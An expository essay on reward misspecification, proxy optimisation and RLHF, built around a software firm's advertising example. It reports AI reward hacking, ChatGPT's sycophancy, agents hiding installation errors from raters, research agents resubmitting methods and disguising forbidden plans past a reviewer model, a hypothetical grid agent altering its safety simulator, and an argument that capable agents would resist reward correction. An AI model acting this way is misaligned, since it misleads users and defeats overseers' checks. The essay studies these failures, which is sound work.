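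In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a busy road. The true goal included short journeys, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger models stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because most of the traffic was already on the main road, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

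As models grew, only one of the four rewards that counted the right things at the wrong weights failed, compared with four of the five that used a different measure or left something out. This agrees with the arithmetic for the software firm, although nine cases are too few to establish a rule. One of the other three wrongly weighted rewards, in the video game, also failed when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer.

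A proxy can rise with the true reward when checked in advance and still fail when optimised. Pan and colleagues found that the two often rose together even in cases that went wrong. The correlation was usually lower in trained agents than in beginners but still strongly positive, and only pairs with a very high correlation seemed safe. As with surrogates, the correlation comes from past behaviour, and a stronger optimiser can find new behaviour, such as parking on a slip road.

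One incomplete reward kept working for a different reason. In the video game Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and scores points by shooting enemies and passing checkpoints. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger models did shoot less, but they also survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores rose. The agents normally had to fly well to survive, and flying well also earned points. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which kept it alive without any flying.)

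Neglected values are therefore safest when the optimiser can't score highly without them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules this out by assuming that the optimiser can always gain by giving up some of a neglected attribute. Suppose instead that the firm's sales depend on its goodwill, so that *a* can't exceed three times *b*. With the original limit of *a*² + *b*² ≤ 100, the optimiser stops at *a* = 9.49 and *b* = 3.16, because losing more goodwill would reduce sales. Utility is 12.65, well above the 10 reached without this dependence. The optimiser still uses up some goodwill, because it protects only goodwill's instrumental value for sales and ignores any terminal value.

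This protection also requires the optimiser to detect the dependence, which it can't do if the lost sales would have come too late for it to record.

The charities also have some instrumental value, because each one that uses the free edition brings in an average of $50 through recommendations. But even a system that could trace those sales would count a charity's use as worth only $50, leaving out the further $250 that the owners think it is worth for its own sake.

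## Whether the true priorities could be written down at all

The owners arrived at $250 for a charity's use of the software by asking themselves what they would give up for it. There may have been no correct answer for them to find. When people say that nobody can turn human values into a reward, they may mean any of three things:

| Claim | For the software firm | What would help |
|---|---|---|
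| No reward function expresses the priorities | The owners have no rate at which they would exchange sales for charities | An instruction richer than a single number |
| A suitable reward function exists, but the principal doesn't know it | The owners would settle on a figure after enough thought, but haven't yet | Reflection, questions and revision |
| The principal knows the reward function, but can't compute it from the available data | The owners are sure of the $250, but can't see which charities use the software | New observations |

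The numbered argument in the first section holds even if some reward function captures the true priorities. If the owners don't know the right weights, or the data can't show what the weights apply to, the stated reward will almost certainly differ from those priorities. Assuming that no such function exists would make the argument harder to state, because "true priorities" has so far meant the weights the principal would choose with full information. If there are no such weights, nobody can say how much value is lost by optimising the stated reward instead.

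Maier, Maier and David (2025) conflate two of these claims in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that human preferences are too vague and dependent on context to write out in full, and that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function (a number for how much they want each outcome). They also argue that heavy optimisation of a proxy can lower the value of the true goal. This last argument assumes that the function exists and is merely hard to write down, because otherwise the true goal would have no value to lower.

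### What a single number can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when this is true. They start from a principal's preferences between histories, which are sequences of events, and between gambles on histories. The hypothesis holds if and only if these preferences meet five conditions:

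1. **Completeness.** Given any two options, the principal prefers one or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** A preference for A over B survives if a coin toss might replace either one with C.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event.

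The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which guarantee a utility for each whole history. Temporal indifference allows a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest event.

The owners' priorities could easily violate temporal indifference. Suppose they value one charity a month at $250, two at $350, and a sale at $500 however many charities came before it. A Markov reward would have to multiply the value of whatever follows the first charity by 0.4 for a second charity to add only $100, but by 1 for a later sale to keep its full $500, and it can't do both. This is easy to fix by letting the reward also depend on how many charities have signed up that month. If the first four conditions hold, a reward that depends on the entire history always works, but Bowling and colleagues point out that computing it may take more memory than any real system has.

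Goals that include a limit on an average can break independence. Suppose the owners want as much profit as possible, provided they reach ten charities a month on average. Plan A reaches 10 charities and earns $1,000, while plan B reaches 8 and earns $5,000, so they choose A. Now suppose that, whichever plan they choose, a fair coin toss decides whether it is replaced with plan C, which reaches 20 charities and earns nothing. The gamble with A averages 15 charities and $500, and the gamble with B averages 14 charities and $2,500. Both gambles meet the limit, so the owners now prefer the one with B. Maximising a single reward can't produce both choices. An advertiser who sets a target return is already using more than a single reward, because the target is also a limit on an average.

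Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) find in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that even very small tasks can be impossible to express as a reward. They define a task as a set of acceptable behaviours, and look for a reward that makes exactly those behaviours the best. Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state.

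The software firm would face this problem if it wanted to run a plain ad in one city and a cartoon ad in another, and didn't mind which city got which. Let P₁ and C₁ be the rewards for the plain and cartoon ads in the first city, and P₂ and C₂ the rewards in the second. The acceptable plans earn P₁ + C₂ and C₁ + P₂, while the unacceptable ones earn P₁ + P₂ and C₁ + C₂. The two acceptable plans together earn the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable plans score higher than both unacceptable ones.

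Abel and colleagues drew sets of 200 random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

But a reward that depends on both cities at once would solve the firm's problem. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) therefore treats the result as a limit on one way of representing goals. Having many separate values doesn't make priorities impossible to write down either. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and that weights that change with the context can be included in the state.

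### Priorities with no exchange rate

Completeness is harder to repair, because more detailed records don't create a preference where the owners have none. Bowling and colleagues distinguish having no preference from indifference. If the owners were indifferent between a $500 sale and two more charities, they would prefer the sale if it rose to $510. If they can't compare the two, they might still have no preference after the increase.

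Suppose the owners, however long they reflect, can say only that a charity's use is worth between $150 and $350. At every figure in that range, they would choose a $500 sale over one charity, and four charities over the sale. For two or three charities, the choice depends on a figure they don't have.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent such a person with several utility functions. In one version, an option is better only if all the functions rank it higher. In their model, a person forced to choose anyway weighs the competing values differently each time, so the answers look like those of someone with a single set of values who makes random mistakes.

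If the owners' figure per charity varies evenly between $150 and $350, they will choose two charities over a $500 sale half the time, and three charities about 92% of the time. A method that assumes one true value would estimate about $250 and treat the variation as error. Benavoli and colleagues also show that deferring to the person is never the best choice for a machine that is certain of such an estimate, because it treats any disagreement as the person's mistake.

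Developers usually train language models on choices between two answers, and the people choosing often can't say that the answers are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues therefore call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". That criticism is too harsh for the software firm, because a system that uses $250 will never choose an option that another beats at every figure from $150 to $350. The firm still loses something, because the system now decides every case the owners had left open.

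Several owners may have a worse problem. Suppose there are three owners. The first prefers advertising, then charity work, then lower prices. The second prefers charity work, then lower prices, then advertising. The third prefers lower prices, then advertising, then charity work. By two votes to one, advertising beats charity work, charity work beats lower prices, and lower prices beat advertising. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains why no reward can fit such a cycle. A reward gives each option a number, and the differences between those numbers around the cycle must add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. The owners need a rule for settling disagreements before they can state any priorities as a firm.

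There may be no reward function that expresses the firm's priorities, but inconsistent answers from the owners don't prove this. People regularly break the classic conditions in experiments, and Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave when pursuing a goal is separate from the goal itself. If the owners give different figures for a lost sale and a donation, but agree on one once someone points this out, they had a priority and misreported it. The system needs a value for *c* before anyone finds out whether the priorities can be expressed.

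### What fills the gaps in a contract

Even owners with definite priorities would struggle to state them in full, just as people struggle to write complete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract with a human agent. An ideal contract would fix the agent's pay for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts fall far short. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

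Economists give several reasons for gaps in contracts, and most apply to rewards too. People can't foresee every situation, and drafting terms for unlikely ones may cost more than it is worth. Some terms would depend on facts that no court could verify, just as the owners' reward depends on software use that the system can't observe. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or are content to let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

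Incomplete contracts between people still work because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Suppose a worker's contract pays for each box carried across a room and doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it. If they broke it, a court might make them pay for it, the employer might fire them, other employers might hear about it, and they would probably feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock over a vase that stood on its shortest route.

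A rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly injured people, the worker should probably ignore the vase, unless perhaps the patients consider it sacred. People handle such cases by predicting what others around them would condemn, and when they can't tell, they can ask a lawyer or go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think an AI system would need the same ability to predict a community's judgement, along with a reward that penalises what the community would condemn.

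A human ad buyer given a target of $10 per conversion would guess that the client is happy to pay $5. Since the August 2026 change, Google's bidding system has not included that assumption.

An optimiser's objective is easier to change than a human agent's contract. A bidding system uses a new conversion value as soon as someone enters it, whereas a person may demand payment for accepting new terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that this advantage may not last, because a sufficiently capable system could resist changes to its reward.

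They also borrow the economic solution of selling the firm to the agent. An agent who owns the firm bears all the financial consequences of its decisions, including those that no contract mentions. The equivalent for an optimiser is a reward that includes broader measures of success. A system that tags photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size and penalised for bad publicity. The software firm could similarly reward its bidding system for the whole firm's profit. But profit responds slowly to any one bid and changes for many other reasons, and it still leaves out how much the owners value the charities for their own sake.

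### How much information a safe reward takes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues try to calculate how much information a designer would have to specify to make a powerful optimiser safe. They use the *mutual information* between the true reward and the proxy, which is how much knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. They measure it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information can't exceed the length of the message the designer sends, whether the message is code or human ratings.

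The designer sets the proxy once, before anyone knows what the environment will allow. The agent then learns the environment and chooses whatever maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two extremes. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

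In a simple case where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, their theorem becomes

> bits needed ≥ D / *p*
>
> D = *q* log₂(*q*/*s*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is the share of outcomes that are safe, *q* is how often the agent must end up with a safe one, and *p* is the chance that a given outcome is within the agent's reach. If one outcome in a million is safe and the agent must reach a safe outcome half the time, D is about 9 bits. The minimum is D divided by *p*, because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible and has to identify safe ones for many contingencies. If *p* is one in ten, the minimum is 90 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, it is 9 billion bits, or just over a gigabyte, and if *p* is one in a million billion, it is more than a petabyte.

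Marklund and colleagues expect *p* to be tiny for complex tasks. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test results. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* for a real system.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one broken vase is bad would learn nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, and argue that the bound stays about as large. But their argument assumes that the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If the groups are broad, such as futures with and without a blackout, a capable agent can nearly always reach some outcome in each. Then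 *p* is close to 1 and the bound is only a few bits. The theorem is therefore most worrying if values are intricate and don't generalise, and it remains an open question how far that is true of people's values.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker optimisation. However little information the proxy contains, some proxy at some level of optimisation does better than the best the designer could expect from an uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. In this result, the agent is penalised for departing from a harmless starting policy, and "optimisation pressure" is the weight on the proxy relative to that penalty.

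Suppose 500 of the firm's 1,000 offers gain nothing per visitor and 490 gain $1, and the surrogate scores all of these correctly. The other 10 are the discounts that score $1.25 but lose $1.75. The starting policy picks an offer at random. With pressure λ, the chance of picking an offer is proportional to *e* raised to the power λ × score.

| Pressure λ | Chance of picking a discount | Average result per visitor |
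|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $0.47 gain |
| 3 | 4% | $0.84 gain |
| 10 | 20% | $0.45 gain |
| 20 | 75% | $1.07 loss |
| No limit | 100% | $1.75 loss |

Moderate pressure nearly doubles the gain, and strong pressure turns it into a loss. The average score rises with each row of the table, so the firm can't find the right level of pressure from the scores alone. It also needs some measurements of the true result, because the theorem shows only that a suitable level exists.

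### When a rough ranking is enough

A business owner might accept all of this and still see little to worry about, because the firm's reward only has to rank the options the system actually faces, not describe every possible future. That takes very little information. Ten bits are enough to identify the best of 1,000 offers, and 22 are enough to rank ten campaigns.

A rough figure often leads to the same choice as an exact one. If a charity's use is worth between $150 and $350 and 40% of sign-ups lead to use, a sign-up is worth between $60 and $140. With a target return of 2, the bid for the click from the charity's treasurer could be between $3.25 and $7.25. Wherever the correct bid falls in that range, the system should buy the click if it costs $3 and decline it if it costs $8. The owners need a more precise figure only for prices within the range, where the gain or loss from a wrong choice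 is fairly small.

The research gives this view some support. Abel and colleagues find that a reward function can express more tasks when acceptable behaviours only have to be nearly the best, provided they beat the unacceptable ones. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, have been benign, and that designers can usually fix a flaw once they find it.

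For a system that bids on familiar kinds of clicks, this seems largely right. It becomes less convincing as the options change. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A system that also designs offers or writes its own ads will come up with options the owners never thought to rank. Fixing flaws as they appear also requires early failures to be visible and tolerable. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The operator could forbid both changes afterwards, but the first sign of trouble might be a catastrophic blackout.

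Even a correct ranking of two outcomes doesn't help when the system receives the same record for both. For example, a charity that uses the software produces the same record as one that signs up and forgets about it.

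## Language models rewarded for approval and for what can be checked

Developers of language models also have to reward a proxy. They want true and useful answers, but no program can check for those in general, so they reward the answers people say they prefer.

In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that explains the raters' choices. It normally assumes that

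> chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

A lead of one point therefore means that raters choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. When raters judge clips of unfinished behaviour, this procedure could reward a promising position as if it were an achievement. Even when they judge finished answers, the score measures only how much people like an answer when they read it.

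### ChatGPT learns to flatter

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

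A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user asks whether to quit her job to sell candles. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering one scores 6 and gets a thumbs-up from 90%. If the reward adds *w* points for every ten percentage points of approval, the frank answer gets a reward of 8 + 6*w* and the flattering one gets 6 + 9*w*. The flattering answer therefore gets the higher reward once *w* exceeds two-thirds. This can happen even if the ratings are accurate for most other answers, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

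OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the trial had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the model.

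OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company relied too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up is a surrogate in the sense used for drugs and discounts. The candle seller can give one as soon as she reads the answer, months before she knows whether quitting was a good idea.

By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and block future releases over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

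### Raters who see only part of the work

ChatGPT's users could read the whole answer, but an agent that edits files or runs other programs does much of its work out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what such an agent learns if raters judge it by what they believe happened. The paper is mainly theoretical, with small simulations to check its predictions.

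In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the rater, who sees only a log. Suppose, with invented values, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't find out. The average value is then 4 if the agent lets errors show and 2 if it hides them.

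If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install it, which would be worth 0. A rater who puts the chance of a hidden error at *p* values this log at −6*p*. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 5 − 3*p* on average, which is more than 4 whenever *p* is below one-third. A rater who isn't suspicious enough trains the agent to hide its failures, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*.

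A rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose a second program installs successfully nine times in ten and normally reports only errors. Success is worth 10 and failure −2. The agent can print a long log to prove that the installation worked, but the rater dislikes reading it, which reduces the value of success to 8. A rater who sees no message assigns probability *q* to the program being installed.

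| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 8.8 | 9*q* − 0.2 |
| Installs with the long log | 7 | 7 |
| Doesn't install | 0 | 10*q* |

The normal log never looks best to the rater, even though it is, because 10*q* is always more than 9*q* − 0.2. The rater trains the agent to print long logs if *q* is below 0.7, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*, and to do nothing if *q* is above 0.7. In the simulations, agents switched from one behaviour to another almost exactly where the theory predicted.

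The general result follows from a simple identity:

> apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

If training picks a behaviour that is worse than the best one but looks better to raters, they must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they would the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, but not that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

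A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would not be misled on average. Developers could also correct for raters' beliefs if they knew them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases where ordinary training had led to the wrong behaviour, and they got the right one in three, once by luck. Even then, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so developers can't learn from any number of ratings whether people would value the two differently. The software firm had the same problem with two ads that produced identical data.

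### Showing raters the consequences

Someone who rates an answer has to predict its consequences, and the answer itself can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a shopper choose among three products. The chatbot knows each product's price and features, but the shopper has to ask about them. A larger language model plays the shopper, decides what to buy and rates the service. Under ordinary training, the shopper gives this rating right after the conversation. Under the new method, the shopper first learns something about the result, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement.

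Liang and colleagues also measured how well the shopper really did. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scores 0.8.

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this true score fell below zero. In one example, the shopper wanted an 8K screen, and the chatbot claimed that two of the products had one when none did. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes answered truthfully.

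Liang and colleagues then tested trained chatbots on 200 people, half of whom used each kind:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so a company that measured only immediate satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. In separate tests outside shopping, the chatbot trained with outcomes also made fewer false claims and protected private information better than the original model. Sycophancy fell only slightly, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

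The simulation worked because the designers already had a list of every product's features, so it could give raters facts they lacked. Designers can't look up whether the candle seller will be glad she quit, or whether a charity will still use the software in ten years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

They also argue that an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot's answer can't influence the simulation's errors. This removes the reward for misleading the rater about the outcome, but the chatbot can still benefit from errors already in the simulation. For example, if the simulation wrongly treats one brand as reliable, recommending that brand gets a higher rating.

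### Rewards measured in the world

A developer could wait for the real consequences instead of simulating them. David Silver and Richard Sutton propose this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that raters who judge plans in advance limit what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover a good plan that the raters undervalue. They would reward agents using "grounded" signals from the environment, such as profits, exam results or a person's heart rate. For example, people who have eaten a cake judge the recipe better than an expert who has only read it.

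Silver and Sutton want users to influence which signals count. If someone asks for help getting fitter, a learned reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's reports of satisfaction would then adjust the mixture over time.

This would catch some of the mistakes raters make when they have to guess. But the software firm's bidding system already has a grounded reward, since sales are events in the world, and that reward still leaves out the charities. The fitness agent could likewise increase someone's steps by encouraging them to walk on an injured ankle. Adjusting the mixture by satisfaction would help if the person complained, but it would also make approval the final test again.

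Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He argues that a sufficiently capable agent would raise the measurements it is rewarded for by any means that worked, including deceiving or coercing the user. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward when they see it causing harm. Byrnes replies that such an agent would foresee the correction and have a reason to prevent it. He thinks that a safe reward may exist but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

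How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. A bidding system can't stop its owners from changing a conversion value, so Byrnes's objection has little force there. The injured ankle problem can occur even without that power if the signal misses something the user cares about.

### Research with a score and research without one

Two studies from August 2026 tested AI on safety research, one on problems with a numerical score and the other on a task that needs judgement.

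*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten faults in small language models, such as deception, sycophancy and social bias. For each fault, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, devising and testing training methods and sharing the results.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five tests. They combined these shares into a score using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest measure.

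The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. When agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over, which is a good reason to reward several imperfect measures together.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents' method closed 82% of the gap, and Anthropic, which supported the work, puts the human result at 20%. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

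Even here, the winning methods did worse than the untrained model on something outside the score, a test of following instructions. They did worse for all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could only detect drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is probably not chance that scores dropped for all ten faults.

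Some agents also cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues found that in 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by luck. In others, agents copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model reviewing it. No cheating attempt produced a winning method.

In the second study, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI models judged research proposals. Safety researchers also scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, they agreed on which proposal was better an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%.

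The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Almost all the models were statistically close to guessing, and each score had a margin of error of around ten points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both rank among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 comparisons, the test can't reliably rank the models.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models seem to have put in very little effort. Both might judge better with more time. But longer reviews would make human judgement harder to use as a reward, since training usually takes thousands of comparisons.

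Language models' research ability looks very different when someone can measure it. In two studies, models did best when somebody else had already chosen the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed problem and measured how much computing they needed to match a human expert's result. The best model was an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, a study in political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to choose better questions.

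That division could mislead a developer who uses AI to check whether the next AI is safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could make people believe a dangerous model is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three attempts in which the scores often failed to reflect what the task was meant to achieve. Each attempt produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who read the records often misunderstood what had happened.

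### Stating the goal in words

Perhaps the software firm should give its optimiser written instructions instead of a number. The owners could hand their advertising to a language model and write: "Sell annual plans at a profit. We also want charities to use the free edition, even if they never pay us. Don't annoy people."

A capable model can infer that a charity's sign-up is worth little if nobody opens the software, and that an owner who will pay up to $10 for a conversion would be happy to pay $5. If it is unclear how many sales the owners would give up to help one more charity, the model can ask. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes a model that fills in routine gaps from context, asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions.

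Instructions in words also help with some effects that leave no data. A model told not to annoy people can avoid the full-page ad if it predicts they would hate it, whereas a bidding system that made the same prediction would have no reason to.

However, a model may understand an instruction and still not follow it. Models trained to win sales and votes made more false claims even when told to be truthful, and some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to hide plans they knew were forbidden. By the time a user writes a brief, developers have already rewarded the model in training for habits that may conflict with it.

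In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But work done without cheating can still be inadequate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

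A model that understands the owners perfectly still has to find out which actions get them what they want. Suppose two ads each bring in 100 charity sign-ups for the same price, but 60 of the charities from the first ad go on to use the software, compared with 20 from the second. If each charity's use is worth $250, the first ad is worth $10,000 more. The model can't tell which ad is better from even an exact explanation of what the owners value and why. If the wording of the ads offers no clue either, the model has to guess, and its expected loss is $5,000.

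The same is true of credit for sales. A broadly trained model's training text would cover the fact that people who search for the firm by name might have bought a plan anyway, but not whether this applied to 80 of the firm's 100 credited sales or to 20. A clear brief also doesn't reduce the noise in sales, so the firm's experiments would need as many people as before.

A language model can look for better evidence. It could email each charity after a month, read the replies and listen to recordings of sales calls for mentions of an ad. It could also recommend switching off the ads on the firm's name in a few regions. Reading thousands of replies was once too expensive for a small firm, so the data could now reflect some value it used to miss. It would still leave out charities that don't reply, and they may be the ones that stopped using the software.

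If the owners want the model to improve with experience, they also need a way to judge how each campaign turned out. They could do this themselves, but they would be rating work they had only partly seen. They could ask another model to do it, but then the first model would learn to produce whatever the second one rates highly. Or they could use the sales figures, but then the benefit to the charities would again have no effect on the rating.

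## Aligning an optimiser whose reward is known to be incomplete

The owners of the software firm can't write a complete reward, but they know that theirs is incomplete and can plan for it. The remedy depends on what is wrong with the reward. It may have a *wrong weight*, such as $25 for a student's download. It may have an *omitted value*, something the firm could record but doesn't reward, such as charity sign-ups when *c* is zero. Or the system's choices may have *hidden value*, good or bad effects that never reach its data, such as the ill will an intrusive ad creates.

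### Revising the reward

In one version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal returns at regular intervals, looks at the state of the world, and either gives the optimiser a new reward or switches it off. Regular intervention alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because an optimiser rewarded for sales might destroy a great deal of charity work to raise sales slightly. The only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it cuts something unrewarded only to free resources for something rewarded.

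The principal should then reward whatever currently brings the most benefit per unit of the scarce resource. In the earlier example with two attributes, a system rewarded only for sales moved from (5, 5) to (8.66, 5) before it began to cut charity work. At that point, a small amount of the resource produces more charity work than sales, so the owners should switch the reward to charity work. Utility then rises from 13.66 to its maximum of 14.14, at (7.07, 7.07). If the owners don't step in again, the system keeps cutting sales, and utility falls back to 13.66 at (5, 8.66) and eventually to 10.

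The guarantee therefore depends on the optimiser staying, between checks, within the region where a higher score still means a better result for the principal. A faster optimiser needs more frequent checks, and the principal has to act on what they find. Facebook, for example, kept rewarding angry reactions for months after its data scientists had reported the harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything its reward leaves out. If charity work has to stay at 5, sales can rise only to 8.66 and utility to 13.66. Every increase in the reward now also raises utility, but charity work never improves.

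Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each check, the principal rewards the attribute that brings the most benefit per unit of resource and the one that brings the least, and the optimiser holds everything else fixed. Suppose the owners also care about goodwill, all three attributes count equally, and their squares can't add up to more than 100:

| Rewarded in this round | Sales | Charity work | Goodwill | Utility |
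|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 8 | 5 | 3.32 | 16.32 |
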